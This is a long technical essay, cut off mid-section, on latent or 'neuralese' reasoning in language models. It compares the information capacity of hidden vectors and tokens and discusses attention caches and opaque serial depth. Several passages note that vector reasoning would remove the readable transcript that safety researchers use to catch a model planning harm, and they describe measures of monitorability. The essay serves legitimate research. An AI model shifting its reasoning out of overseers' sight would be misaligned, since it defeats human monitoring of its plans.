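# Bandwidth and expressivity arguments for latent reasoning over text reasoning

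## The argument that hidden vectors should reason better than text

Latent reasoning is a family of methods in which a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) passes intermediate results from one step of its reasoning to the next as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and not only as written words. Most language models reason in text, writing out their working a word or so at a time and reading it back. The main theoretical argument for latent reasoning is that a vector seems to carry far more information than a written word, so a model that passes vectors along should reason better. Versions of this argument go back to at least 2021, and by 2026 several research groups were building models based on it. People who worry about AI safety often call such reasoning "neuralese" because humans cannot simply read it.

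### How a language model writes

Suppose someone asks a model, "Ana buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 5. How many are left?" The model has written "3 × 12 =" and must produce what comes next.

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A lookup table turns each token into an embedding, the vector that represents the token before the first layer. The embedding then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to this running vector, which engineers also call the "residual stream". Its value for one token position at a given layer is the hidden state, usually several thousand numbers long. One trip through all the layers is a forward pass, and the model's design fixes its length. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, has 94 layers. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay from the research group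 Aether, counts these as about 470 operations that must happen one after another.

After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Here it might give "36" a probability of 97%, "35" 1%, and all other tokens the remaining 2% combined. The software samples one token from these probabilities, and "36" is added to the text. The next forward pass starts at the first layer with the embedding of "36", and the process repeats until the answer is finished.

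The top-layer hidden state that produced "36" is not carried into the new pass. If it also held information about what comes next, such as the 5 broken eggs to subtract, that information is not in the token. The new pass can still use attention, which lets the current position read, at each layer, results stored from earlier positions in the attention cache, or KV cache. But *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that only higher layers can read a result that an earlier position computed at a given layer, so only the sampled token returns to the bottom of the stack for a fresh round of processing.

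A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out as tokens before its answer, such as "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 5 = 31". This helps because once the model has written "36", the next pass can use all its layers for the subtraction. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) of Google DeepMind accept that this works, but call it a "cop out" for small everyday inferences, such as keeping track of which sense of "bank" a conversation is about. People make these inferences without talking themselves through them, and the researchers would like models to do the same inside their activations.

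### Four designs called latent reasoning

The term "latent reasoning" covers designs that differ considerably in what they pass from one step to the next, and Mozer and colleagues warn that people easily conflate them.

**Continuous thoughts** temporarily replace tokens. After "3 × 12 =", for example, the model uses its final hidden state, unchanged, as the next input instead of generating a word. It repeats this for some number of steps, which don't appear in the transcript, and then resumes writing. The best-known example is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024. They fine-tuned an ordinary pretrained model to accept its own hidden states as input.

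**Weighted mixtures of token embeddings** stay closer to the vocabulary than continuous thoughts, which can be any vector the top layer produces. Instead of drawing one token, the model averages the embeddings of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. If "36" has a probability of 97%, the result is nearly its plain embedding. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the next pass receives an equal mix of their embeddings, so the model doesn't have to commit to either.

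**Repeated layers**, also known as looped transformers, run the same block of layers several times at one position before the model moves on. This adds computation per token without adding weights, and some versions learn when to stop. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Inkling 2 Mini, a Thinking Machines Lab model that runs its middle layers three times for each token. Looping doesn't change what passes from one position to the next, which is still a sampled token plus the cache. So a looped model reasons in vectors for longer at each position, but the objection that the channel between positions is too narrow applies to it as much as to an ordinary model.

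**Latent feedback** keeps the sampled token and sends the hidden state along with it. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) writes the simplest version in one line:

*u*ₜ = *e*ₜ + *W* · rms(*h*ₜ₋₁)

Here *u*ₜ is the input to the stack at position *t*, *e*ₜ is the embedding of the token just sampled, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the top-layer hidden state at the previous position, "rms" rescales that state to a standard size, and *W* is a learned matrix. In the egg problem, the pass after "36" would start from the embedding of "36" plus a transformed copy of the state that produced it. If *W* is zero, the model is an ordinary language model.

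Variants differ in how they combine the hidden state with the token embedding, and in which layers the state comes from and goes to. Wang and colleagues use the token embedding as a gate instead of adding the two vectors. The gate multiplies each number in the transformed hidden state by a value between 0 and 1. *T^2MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) feeds a middle layer's output back to an earlier layer, and Xiong and colleagues let every part of the stack read the previous position's outputs at its own depth and above. The basic version needs little extra compute because the model has already computed the state it feeds back. Wang and colleagues put the extra work at under 1% of a forward pass. The model still writes ordinary text, but the hidden state now also passes from the top of the stack to the bottom.

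### The argument from bandwidth

The best-known statement of the argument is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a month-by month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In March 2027, thousands of copies of OpenBrain's AI researcher help the company make several breakthroughs, one of which supplements the model's written scratchpad with "neuralese recurrence and memory". A box beside the story explains what this means and why it would matter.

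The box compares a model that reasons in text to a person with short-term memory loss, who has to keep writing thoughts down to know what is going on a few minutes later. Such a person could make slow progress on a mathematics problem, but remembering would be far easier. It then argues that information can pass from later layers back to earlier ones only through tokens, so any line of reasoning with more serial steps than the model has layers must pass through tokens. With a vocabulary of about 100,000, one token holds log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits, about as much as a single number in the residual stream if those numbers are stored in 16 bits, as the box assumes. The residual stream holds thousands of such numbers, so a model that passed it back to its early layers would have a high-dimensional chain of thought, "potentially transmitting over 1,000 times more information".

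*AI 2027* treats the practical side more carefully than people who quote the thousandfold figure tend to. It said in April 2025 that no leading AI company was known to have put the idea into its frontier models, and suggested that this was because the performance gain was small next to the loss of training efficiency. An ordinary model can learn from every word of "This is an example" at once, because the training text already supplies the input at each position. With neuralese, the input at "is" also depends on a vector that the model must first compute at "This", and so on for each later word. *AI 2027* forecast that this tradeoff would look much better by April 2027, partly because better techniques would be found and partly because a growing share of training would happen after the stage where models learn to predict existing text. Some of those techniques have since appeared. Designers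 of latent feedback now run a few passes over the whole training text, each using the hidden states from the one before. According to *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, two or three passes usually come close to true step-by-step feedback.

*An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes everything that a forward pass computes beyond about 17 bits as "deleted" for the next pass, and holds that the attention cache does not change this. Cai and colleagues similarly write that decoding "compresses rich hidden computation through token space", which makes it hard for intermediate states of reasoning to persist. According to Wang and colleagues, the narrow channel leaves a model with two bad options: use tokens to write out its intermediate state, or recompute that state at every position.

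A related argument is that text reasoning wastes tokens. *The Latent Space*, a survey of the field by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), observes that a chain of thought for a hard problem can run to thousands of tokens, and argues that most of them serve to keep the prose grammatical and on topic. If so, text carries even less reasoning per token than its theoretical bandwidth suggests, and a model that could skip those tokens might reach the answer in fewer steps.

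K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021) that vector embeddings are "strictly more expressive" than words, since they can designate anything a word can and more. For example, a vector encoding an image can specify a particular face in a way that would be hard to match with a paragraph of description. Drexler's longer report, *QNRs* (2021), adds that vocabularies are "nondifferentiable", which means that there is no such thing as a slightly different token. Neural networks learn through millions of tiny adjustments, which can be made to a vector but not to a choice between "36" and "35". In *LLMs and Beyond* (2025), Drexler notes that 4,096 dimensions, the width of some of Meta's Llama models, can fit more than 10²⁰ vectors that all point in clearly different directions.

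Drexler's 2021 proposal, however, is for a written medium, a sort of library for machines, in which embeddings replace words and networks of links (graphs) replace syntax. He was not proposing to feed hidden states back into a model, and he writes that plain sequences of embeddings are a poor model for a machine's native language. Later writers extended the idea to latent reasoning. The Aether essay paraphrases Drexler as saying that it would be strange if the best language for machines that can use expressive vectors consisted of "mouth noises".

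The same essay also argues, without arithmetic, that neuralese must in the limit be at least as powerful as text, because a model capable of long hidden computation can do whatever a text-reasoning model does and can also use hidden computation whenever that is more efficient. For latent feedback this is almost trivially true, since setting *W* to zero recovers the ordinary model. The argument concerns what a model could do with some setting of the weights, and leaves open whether training would find that setting.

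### The argument in four premises

Put together, these statements come to something like this:

1. A hidden state passed from one step to the next can carry far more information than a sampled token.
2. The small capacity of the token channel is what limits reasoning in text.
3. With a wider channel, a model can compute things it otherwise could not, or compute the same things in fewer steps.
4. The wider channel stays reliable over long chains of reasoning, and what a model learns to do with it carries over to new problems.

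So latent reasoning should outperform reasoning in text.

*AI 2027* gives numbers for premise 1 and asserts premise 2 when it calls the token limit "hugely limiting". Drexler's claim about expressiveness supports premises 1 and 3. The *AI 2027* box doesn't argue for premise 4, but the conclusion depends on it, because a channel that carries a thousand times as much information is not useful if that information becomes unusable after fifty steps.

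Critics of premise 1 object that it equates the information in a hidden state with the memory needed to store its thousands of 16-bit numbers. The next forward pass may be able to tell apart only a small fraction of the vectors that the format allows, so the gap in usable information between a token and a hidden state could be much smaller than the thousandfold figure suggests.

Premise 2 is the most disputed. One objection is that the attention cache also carries vectors from earlier positions to later ones, so a new pass has more to use than the token. Another is that although a single token carries little information, a model can write thousands of them. The Aether essay suggests that the vocabulary may sort the space of vectors into the "bins that we care about", in which case most of what sampling discards was not worth keeping. The content of the top-layer state is also in doubt. Training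 shapes that state to predict the next token, which the next position receives anyway, so Xiong and colleagues suspect that the top layer may not be the best one to feed back.

The objection to premise 3 is that a written chain of thought already lets a model carry out long serial computations, so a wider channel may make little more possible. Wang and colleagues partly concede this for their own design, in which generating a given number of tokens takes the same order of serial depth with or without latent feedback. The second half of the premise, about fewer steps, is largely unaffected.

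Sceptics of premise 4 argue that rounding each step to a token is useful because it removes small errors. An error in a vector goes straight into the next step and may grow there, whereas choosing a token discards anything too small to change the choice. The Aether essay mentions this, and adds that a hard bottleneck may help early layers specialize in basic processing, because they don't have to handle everything the last pass computed. It also points out that models can learn from the large amount of written reasoning on the internet, but there is no comparable collection of latent thoughts.

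Other common objections are compatible with all four premises. Latent reasoning makes training harder to run in parallel, and it removes the transcript that developers use to find bugs and safety researchers use to catch a model planning something it should not. A company might decline to build such a model for these reasons even if it reasoned better.

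## How many bits a token and a hidden state can carry

The claim that a hidden state carries over a thousand times more information than a token compares two upper limits. A token could carry 16.6 bits if every entry in the vocabulary were equally likely, and a hidden state takes up tens of thousands of bits of memory. In practice, both carry far less than these limits. The measured gap is much smaller than the claimed one, but a hidden state still carries more than a token.

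Some terms from information theory help here. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about an outcome before seeing it. For outcomes with probabilities *p*ᵢ, it is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A token drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 16.6 bits, the maximum for a vocabulary of that size. In the egg problem, "36" has a probability of 97%, so someone who already knows the probabilities learns very little from seeing it. The entropy there is only 0.2 to 0.6 bits, depending on how probability is divided among the rarest candidates.

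Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another: *I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*), where the last term is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Y* is known. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between a channel's input and output that any way of using the channel can achieve. If a sender picks one of *N* signals and the receiver never confuses them, the capacity is log₂ *N* bits. The condition that signals are never confused matters a lot for vectors, because two vectors that differ only in the last decimal place count as one signal if the next forward pass treats them alike.

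### The arithmetic behind the thousandfold figure

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has hidden states of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one hidden state takes up 65,536 bits, as much as about 3,900 tokens at 16.6 bits each. By this count, the "over 1,000 times" in *AI 2027* is conservative. *Reflections on Neuralese*, an online essay, makes the same comparison for the older model GPT-2 but warns that there are many reasons not to expect that ratio in practice. Its author doesn't list them because of a policy against publicly pointing out ways to improve frontier models.

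*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* counts the conversion of the hidden state into probabilities as part of the loss, but that step need not lose anything. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that the full list of probabilities still encodes the final hidden state, up to a linear transformation. The model scores each token by multiplying the hidden state *h* by a vector of weights *w* for that token, so any two probabilities give one linear equation:

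ln(*p*₃₅ / *p*₃₆) = (*w*₃₅ − *w*₃₆) · *h*

With a vocabulary of 100,000, the token probabilities give far more equations than the 4,096 unknowns in *h*, so someone who knew the weights and could read every probability precisely could solve for the hidden state. Sampling one token discards nearly all of this information.

### How finely the next pass can read a vector

A better estimate of a vector's capacity has to count only differences that a reader can use. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, give a formula for this. They built a compressor that turns web search results into a few vectors for an AI agent to read, and they compare the capacity of *n* tokens with that of *m* vectors:

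*C*(text) = *n* · log₂|*V*|

*C*(vectors) = *m* · *d*eff · log₂ *B*

Here |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. *d*eff is the number of effective dimensions, meaning how many of the vector's numbers can vary usefully and independently, so two numbers that always rise and fall together count as one dimension. *B* is how many values of each number the reader can distinguish, so 0.501 and 0.502 count as one level if the next pass reacts identically to both. The formula assumes that every combination of levels can occur. Liu and colleagues add that the usable information still depends on how well one model writes the vector and the other reads it.

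Even if the reader could tell only whether each number in the vector was positive or negative (*B* = 2), 17 independent numbers out of 4,096 would carry more bits than a token. So premise 1 is fairly safe as a claim that vectors can carry more information than tokens, but how much more is hard to determine.

Efforts to shrink models to run on cheaper hardware provide indirect evidence about *B*. Engineers round a model's activations (the numbers flowing through it) to fewer bits and measure how much worse the model gets. In *Few Bits, One Law* (2026), cutting activations from 8 bits to 4 lowered a small Llama 3 model's accuracy by only 0.89 percentage points, compared with 6.97 points for an older rounding method. *Energy-Efficient and Dequantization-Free Q-LLMs* (2025) rounded both the weights and the activations of Llama-2-7B, and the model still worked at 4 bits but collapsed at 1 or 2.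 Four bits per number therefore seem to be nearly enough, so a 4,096-number vector would carry 16,384 bits, or about as much as 990 tokens.

That is probably still too high. Rounding experiments show which differences a model can do without, but not that it can use all the others. Activations are also very uneven. *PLoQ* (2026), another rounding method, starts from the observation that a few dimensions are consistently much larger than the rest. The software usually fits one scale to each token's whole vector, so the large values stretch the scale and leave only a few of the sixteen levels for the small ones. These experiments also round the inputs to matrix multiplications inside the layers, which is not quite the same as rounding a hidden state carried from one pass to the next.

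Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, derive lower ratios from theory, calculating that latent thoughts can be 235.7, 377.1 and 471.4 times more efficient than text for Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The formula above gives these figures if each number has three levels, which is a low value for *B*, and every dimension counts in full, which is a high value for *d*eff. The reduction in practice was far smaller. Their system, a team of models that exchange vectors, used 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens than a team that exchanged text, or roughly three to six times fewer.

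### Packing text into one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how much a vector can hold. They froze a language model, put one vector in front of its input, and adjusted that vector in up to 5,000 small steps until the model reproduced a chosen text from it. They ran a new search for each text. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector with 99% accuracy.

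Much of any passage is predictable, so the model can supply part of it without the vector. To isolate the vector's contribution, Kuratov and colleagues measured how many bits of the model's uncertainty about the text the vector removed. For Llama-3.1-8B, it removed about 4,870 bits for published books, 4,770 for fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024, and 4,540 for random words, even though the longest random-word passage was only 792 tokens. These similar totals suggest that the vector's capacity has a limit that depends little on the text.

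A capacity of 4,870 bits is only about 7% of the vector's storage size, or 1.2 bits per number, but it equals about 290 tokens at 16.6 bits each. The method doesn't save disk space, because the vector takes up more room than the plain text. Capacity also depends heavily on the model reading the vector. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both use vectors of 2,048 numbers, but Pythia recovered about 790 bits from one and Llama 2,120.

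Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that the 99% threshold can overstate how much text a model reproduces on its own. The original scoring gave the model the correct preceding words at every step. When Llama-3.1-8B had to continue from its own output, an early mistake could corrupt everything after it, and average accuracy fell to 40%. They instead lengthened the target one token at a time and stopped when they could no longer get perfect reproduction. This gave an average of 1,438 tokens and about 4,390 bits, so the earlier estimate holds up reasonably well. They also cut the model down to its first few layers and briefly retrained it. With four layers it could recover 400 tokens from a vector, and with one layer 97. The measured capacity of a vector therefore depends partly on the model's ability to decode it.

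In both experiments, the model had hundreds of forward passes for this unpacking. *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) allowed only one. Llama-3.1-8B was given a vector specific to the text, followed by many copies of a second vector that could be reused across texts, and had to predict every token at once. It could recover 362 tokens of a book, or about 830 bits. For natural text, decoding in a single pass usually recovered about half as much information as decoding step by step, and a fifth as much in the worst cases.

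| Estimate for one vector of 4,096 numbers | Bits | Equivalent in 16.6-bit tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Storage size, 16 bits per number | 65,536 | 3,900 |
| Rounded to 4 bits per number | 16,384 | 990 |
| Three levels per number, as in Zou and colleagues | 6,490 | 390 |
| Packed by search, 99% accuracy (Kuratov and colleagues) | 4,870 | 290 |
| Packed by search, perfect accuracy (Tarasov and colleagues) | 4,390 | 260 |
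| Packed by search, read in one pass (Mezentsev and Oseledets) | 830 | 50 |

The last three rows are measurements, but of vectors that a model would be unlikely to produce on its own. The researchers knew the target text and could try thousands of small changes to each vector, which took 10 to 20 minutes for a long text on a larger model. A model that reasons in vectors has to produce each one in a single forward pass, with no target text to check it against.

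Encoders that work in a single pass fit far less into a vector. According to Kuratov and colleagues, they can rarely store more than about ten tokens without losing any. Their results imply that book text contains about 3 bits per token that Llama could not predict, so ten tokens contain about 30 bits, less than two tokens can carry at full capacity. This doesn't establish a limit for written vectors, because the designers of these encoders mainly wanted to save computation. Encoders also do better when they don't have to preserve every word. Liu and colleagues' compressor keeps mainly what affects the agent's next action, and it cut total token use by 70% to 89% while the agent's answers improved.

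A packed vector may also be of no use for reasoning. Tarasov and colleagues put one in front of the text it encoded and tested the model on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage should continue. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, where guessing would score 25%, even though the model could still read the original text. On another test, where the model had to write its answer, accuracy dropped almost to zero. A random vector in the same place did little harm. They conclude that the packed vector works by "brittle steering", pushing the model to recite one particular text and disrupting its normal processing in the early layers. Latent reasoning needs vectors whose contents the next pass can use, and these experiments don't show that a vector can hold thousands of bits in that form.

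Such a code might also be hard to learn. Kuratov and colleagues found that searches from different starting points ended at very different vectors for the same text, and that blends of two good vectors reproduced the text with errors. Mezentsev and Oseledets, however, could connect their solutions by curved paths along which the model still recovered the text, so they think a model might learn to produce such vectors directly.

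### Text makes up for narrow tokens with length

Comparing one vector with one token also understates the capacity of text, because models reason over many tokens. Text can carry more bits as it gets longer, so about 3,900 tokens match the full storage size of the vector, and 290 match the information Kuratov and colleagues could extract from it. Reasoning models write much more than that. *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) reports that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, averaged 14,082 tokens per problem on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. QwQ-32B's larger vocabulary allows 17.2 bits per token, so its text could have carried about 240,000 bits per problem.

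Of course, a latent reasoner can take more steps as well. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, therefore compare the two by the step of reasoning. Let *R* be the reasoning behind a solution to problem *x*, or at least everything in it that matters for the task. If a written chain *C* has *T* steps with an average of *n* tokens each, then

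*I*(*R*; *C* | *x*) ≤ *H*(*C* | *x*) ≤ *T* · *n* · log₂|*V*|

The first inequality holds because a message cannot reveal more about anything than its own entropy. For a latent chain *L*, with *g* vectors per step, *d* numbers per vector and at most *B*eff reliable bits per number, the bound is

*I*(*R*; *L* | *x*) ≤ *T* · *g* · *d* · *B*eff

Suppose a written step is a sentence of 20 tokens and a latent step is one vector of 4,096 numbers. The sentence can carry up to 332 bits. If the vector has 16 reliable bits per number, it can carry almost 200 times as much. If it has only the 1.2 bits per number found in the packing experiments, it can carry about 15 times as much.

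The bound does not specify *B*eff, and the comparison assumes that a latent chain has one step for each written step. Both lines are only ceilings. Chen and colleagues say that written reasoning has much lower entropy than its ceiling, and that noise or irrelevant patterns may fill the vectors. In one of their experiments, the spare capacity did not help GPT-2 solve school mathematics problems. Trained to use latent steps with only the final answers as feedback, it did no better than a version with no chain of thought. Most of the training signal reached only the first latent step. Results improved when written solutions guided the training, and accuracy rose with the amount of written reasoning that a separate decoder could recover from the vectors.

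*Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese*, an online post, suggests another way to raise capacity per step, if that is the problem. A small decoder could turn each output vector into several tokens, or even a sentence, as input to the next pass. The model would get more bandwidth, and people could still follow what it wrote.

Text also has a gap between theoretical and usable capacity. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) studies how much text an AI agent needs to keep track of a changing situation. The facts in its benchmark amount to 110 to 281 bits, which would in theory fit into 7 to 17 tokens. In ordinary language, the models needed about 20 tokens for each component of the situation. A compact code reduced this to about 10.5, but the models read it less reliably.

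### How much of the token channel reasoning uses

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, ran Qwen3-8B on AIME problems and calculated the entropy at each of more than a million tokens. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had one above 0.672, which is about 1 bit if the calculation used natural logarithms (the paper doesn't specify). The most predictable tokens tended to be word endings and pieces of mathematical expressions. The least predictable, which the researchers call "forking tokens", were words like "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could go in several directions.

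Later measurements look similar. Zhao and colleagues analysed 115 million tokens of QwQ-32B's reasoning and found an average of 1.27 bits per token, excluding common phrases, most of which were even more predictable. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the most predictable 60% of tokens contributed almost nothing to the total. So an average reasoning token uses perhaps a thirteenth of the available capacity.

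One reading is that text carries information inefficiently. At 1.27 bits per token, QwQ's 14,000 tokens on an AIME problem contain about 18,000 bits, which would fit into four vectors packed as tightly as the ones in Kuratov's experiments. It would be surprising if a model needed 14,000 forward passes to express 18,000 bits.

But removing this waste has proved difficult. Zhao and colleagues added 250 "supertokens" to the vocabulary, each standing for a frequent phrase, and trained models to use them. This shortened reasoning by 8.1% on average. Accuracy clearly fell in one of 15 comparisons. The other 14 showed no clear loss, but most were too small to rule one out. Researchers report cuts of 20% to 73% from methods that delete or rewrite whole steps, mostly on short chains of thought. On long chains, other researchers found that one of these methods, TokenSkip, lowered accuracy by more than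 20 percentage points.

Predictable text may also contribute more to reasoning than its entropy suggests. The "36" in the egg problem, for example, has almost no entropy, but writing it down still saves the next pass some computation. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that removing reasoning steps according to their entropy was no better than removing them at random, and that information about the task was spread over the whole chain. It also notes that researchers disagree about what entropy in a reasoning trace measures.

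The other reading is that reasoning seldom needs the capacity. A commenter under *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese* points out that models could easily pack more information into their chains of thought, and that reinforcement learning should find ways to do so if bandwidth were scarce. Another commenter says that models' written reasoning is full of stock phrases and repetition, whereas a model short of bandwidth should write something closer to a multilingual *Finnegans Wake*.

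In experiments by Wang, Yu and colleagues, reinforcement learning mostly preserved the pattern of high- and low-entropy tokens. After training, about 87% of the positions with the highest entropy were the same as in the original model. Entropy rose mainly at tokens where it was already high, and most tokens remained predictable.

I find this second reading more convincing for the average token, but it doesn't settle what happens at the forks. Entropy there measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, not how much other information in the hidden state would have helped the next pass. A low average over a million tokens could easily hide a few thousand where a lot of that information was lost. Models also learn to write from human text, and Wang, Yu and colleagues think most tokens are so predictable because the model needs to stay fluent. A model might therefore keep writing ordinary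 sentences even when a denser code would work better.

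## What the attention cache carries and what only the token returns

When the reasoning could continue in several ways, the hidden state may hold much that the sampled token leaves out, but the next pass can usually get that material from the attention cache. For each position, every layer stores a key vector and a value vector there, both computed from the hidden state the layer receives. In Llama-3.1-8B, these come to 2,048 numbers in each of 32 layers, or about a million bits per position at 16 bits per number. That is sixteen times the storage size of the single hidden state that latent feedback would carry. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* is therefore mostly wrong to describe everything beyond the 17-bit token as "deleted", though it is right in one respect, which concerns where in the stack the next pass can use the stored vectors.

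### Which earlier states a layer can reach

Wang and colleagues, who built the full-bandwidth transformer, accept that attention across positions is wide. The bottleneck they describe runs from high layers to low ones. In an ordinary transformer, the earlier states that can influence layer ℓ at position *t* are

*R*(*t*, ℓ) = {(*t*′, ℓ′) : *t*′ < *t*, ℓ′ < ℓ}

This set includes every earlier position *t*′, but only the layers ℓ′ below ℓ. In the egg problem, suppose layer 60 of a 94-layer model computes, at the "=" sign, that 5 eggs still have to be subtracted. When the model then processes "36", layers 61 to 94 can read that result from the cache, but layers 1 to 60 cannot. If 34 layers are enough for the subtraction, this restriction does not hurt the model.

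Wang and colleagues call a result held in the attention cache "depth-frozen". Each time a later position uses it, the result moves up at least one layer, so a chain of results passed through the cache ends after at most 94 links, however long the text is. The top layer's output never enters the cache.

With latent feedback, the condition on ℓ′ disappears, and every layer can reach states from all layers at earlier positions. For layer 10 at the thousandth position, this raises the number of reachable states from about 10,000 to about 95,000. The second figure overstates the gain because a state counts as reachable if any path leads from it to the current layer. The paths from the newly reachable states run through a single vector, which can't hold them all.

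This distinction often comes up in forum discussions of neuralese. One commenter asked how much removing the tokens would add, since attention already gives the model thousands of dimensions to work with. Another answered "a lot", because the number of sequential steps is limited by the number of layers unless something returns to the beginning. That is true, but in a model that reasons in text, the token does return to the beginning. The remaining disagreement is over whether 17 bits per token is enough.

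Another commenter in a different thread described a less obvious drawback. Suppose layer 20 is the first to detect that a text is about politics. At the next position, layer 20 has to detect this again from scratch, and only layer 21 can use the earlier result. Several layers may then have to learn the same skill, which wastes some of the model's depth even when the model can still compute each result.

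### Finished work rather than new information

A hidden state is a deterministic function of the text so far and the model's weights, so anyone who has both can run the model again and get the same vector, apart from small rounding differences. The conditional entropy *H*(*h* | text) is therefore 0, and the vector's thousands of bits add nothing for a reader who already has the text. The packing experiments measured how much information a reader could recover from a vector alone, but the next forward pass also has access to the whole text.

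The reverse is also nearly true. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely lead to different final hidden states, and they found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. Their proof assumes exact numbers. At 16 bits per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers has too few possible values to be different for every prompt once prompts exceed about 3,900 tokens. For the prompts people write, though, text and hidden state seem to determine each other.

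Only the sampling step in the loop can add information in Shannon's sense. If "wait" and "so" each have a probability of 50%, choosing between them adds one bit that no earlier state contained. The model samples nothing during a series of continuous thoughts, so they contain no information beyond the question and the weights.

Wang and colleagues found that this holds for latent feedback too when they tried to rebuild a model's cache from its written output alone. They used four math solutions, averaging 420 tokens, that the model had written while feeding its hidden states back. Three forward passes over the finished text reproduced the cache with an error of about 1.2%, and the model's top choice for the next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Three passes can follow a vector through only two rounds of feedback, so longer chains of feedback apparently contributed little in these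 solutions that the text did not already supply.

None of this makes the hidden state worthless, because working something out again takes effort. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in code. In Shannon's theory the encrypted message tells the interceptor as much as the plain one, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. To an actual reader it says almost nothing. They therefore define information relative to a family *V* of predictors that the reader is able to run:

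*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*) that any predictor *f* in *V* can achieve

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

Here *f*[*X*](*Y*) is the probability the predictor gives the true answer *Y* after seeing *X*, and ∅ means it sees nothing. If *V* contains every possible function, *I*ᵥ is ordinary mutual information. For a limited reader, processing the data can increase *I*ᵥ, as decryption does, but it can't increase Shannon's mutual information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also objects that the classical theory assumes observers with unlimited computing power, and proposes a measure of what a limited observer can learn from data.

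For latent reasoning, the limited reader is the bottom of the layer stack in the next forward pass. Wang and colleagues used short pieces of code to test what information is usable there. One kind stated a required count and a completed count, such as 4 and 9, followed by up to 256 lines that changed nothing, and ended in a colon. The researchers trained a linear classifier, one of the simplest predictors, to tell whether the two counts matched from the vector entering the first layer at the colon. In ordinary processing that vector is the embedding of a colon, and the classifier did no better than chance. When the vector also included the previous position's top-layer state, accuracy was 99.6%. With that state included, accuracy was 100% on a second task, which required remembering a bit set at the start.

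The answer was already in the text, and ordinary processing recovered it after several layers, whereas feedback made it usable at once. The paper notes that a classifier's success shows that the answer is present in the vector, but the model might not use it.

How much this head start is worth depends on the depth at which a result appears. If the model can work something out in five of its 94 layers, recomputing it at each position takes little extra compute, since the pass runs through those layers anyway. If a result first appears at layer 90, each later position can recompute it, but again only at layer 90, with four layers left to use it, so a text-reasoning model has to write the result down to build on it at length.

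### Text already supplies the depth

People who argue from bandwidth tend to underrate how much a model achieves by writing its reasoning down. Serial depth is the number of computing steps that have to happen one after another. A model with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens can perform on the order of *T* · *L* of them, so a 94-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can run a chain of 94,000 layers. Wang and colleagues concede that latent feedback does not raise this figure. *AI 2027* is right that long lines of reasoning must pass through tokens, but that restricts only what can pass from one stretch of 94 layers to the next, not the number of steps.

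Latent feedback changes how much of the depth people can follow, which researchers measure as opaque serial depth. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, define it roughly as the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through an interpretable bottleneck, such as written text. In the open models they examined, it mostly tracked the number of layers and had grown slowly. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes that developers aim for high serial depth and low opaque serial depth, a combination that reasoning in text already offers.

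The same computation can have a very different opaque serial depth depending on whether people can interpret the vectors a model passes between steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates upper bounds on this depth for a model that revises its text over many steps. If people can't interpret the vectors, the bound is 608,016 steps, which is 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model. If they can, it is 23,571 steps, or 1.1 times the Gemma figure.

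### Adding positions without feeding anything back

Replacing a model's chain of thought with filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a counting sequence, shows what the cache can do on its own. Each filler token gives the model another position at which to compute, and later positions can read the results through the cache, but the token itself carries none of those results back to the first layer.

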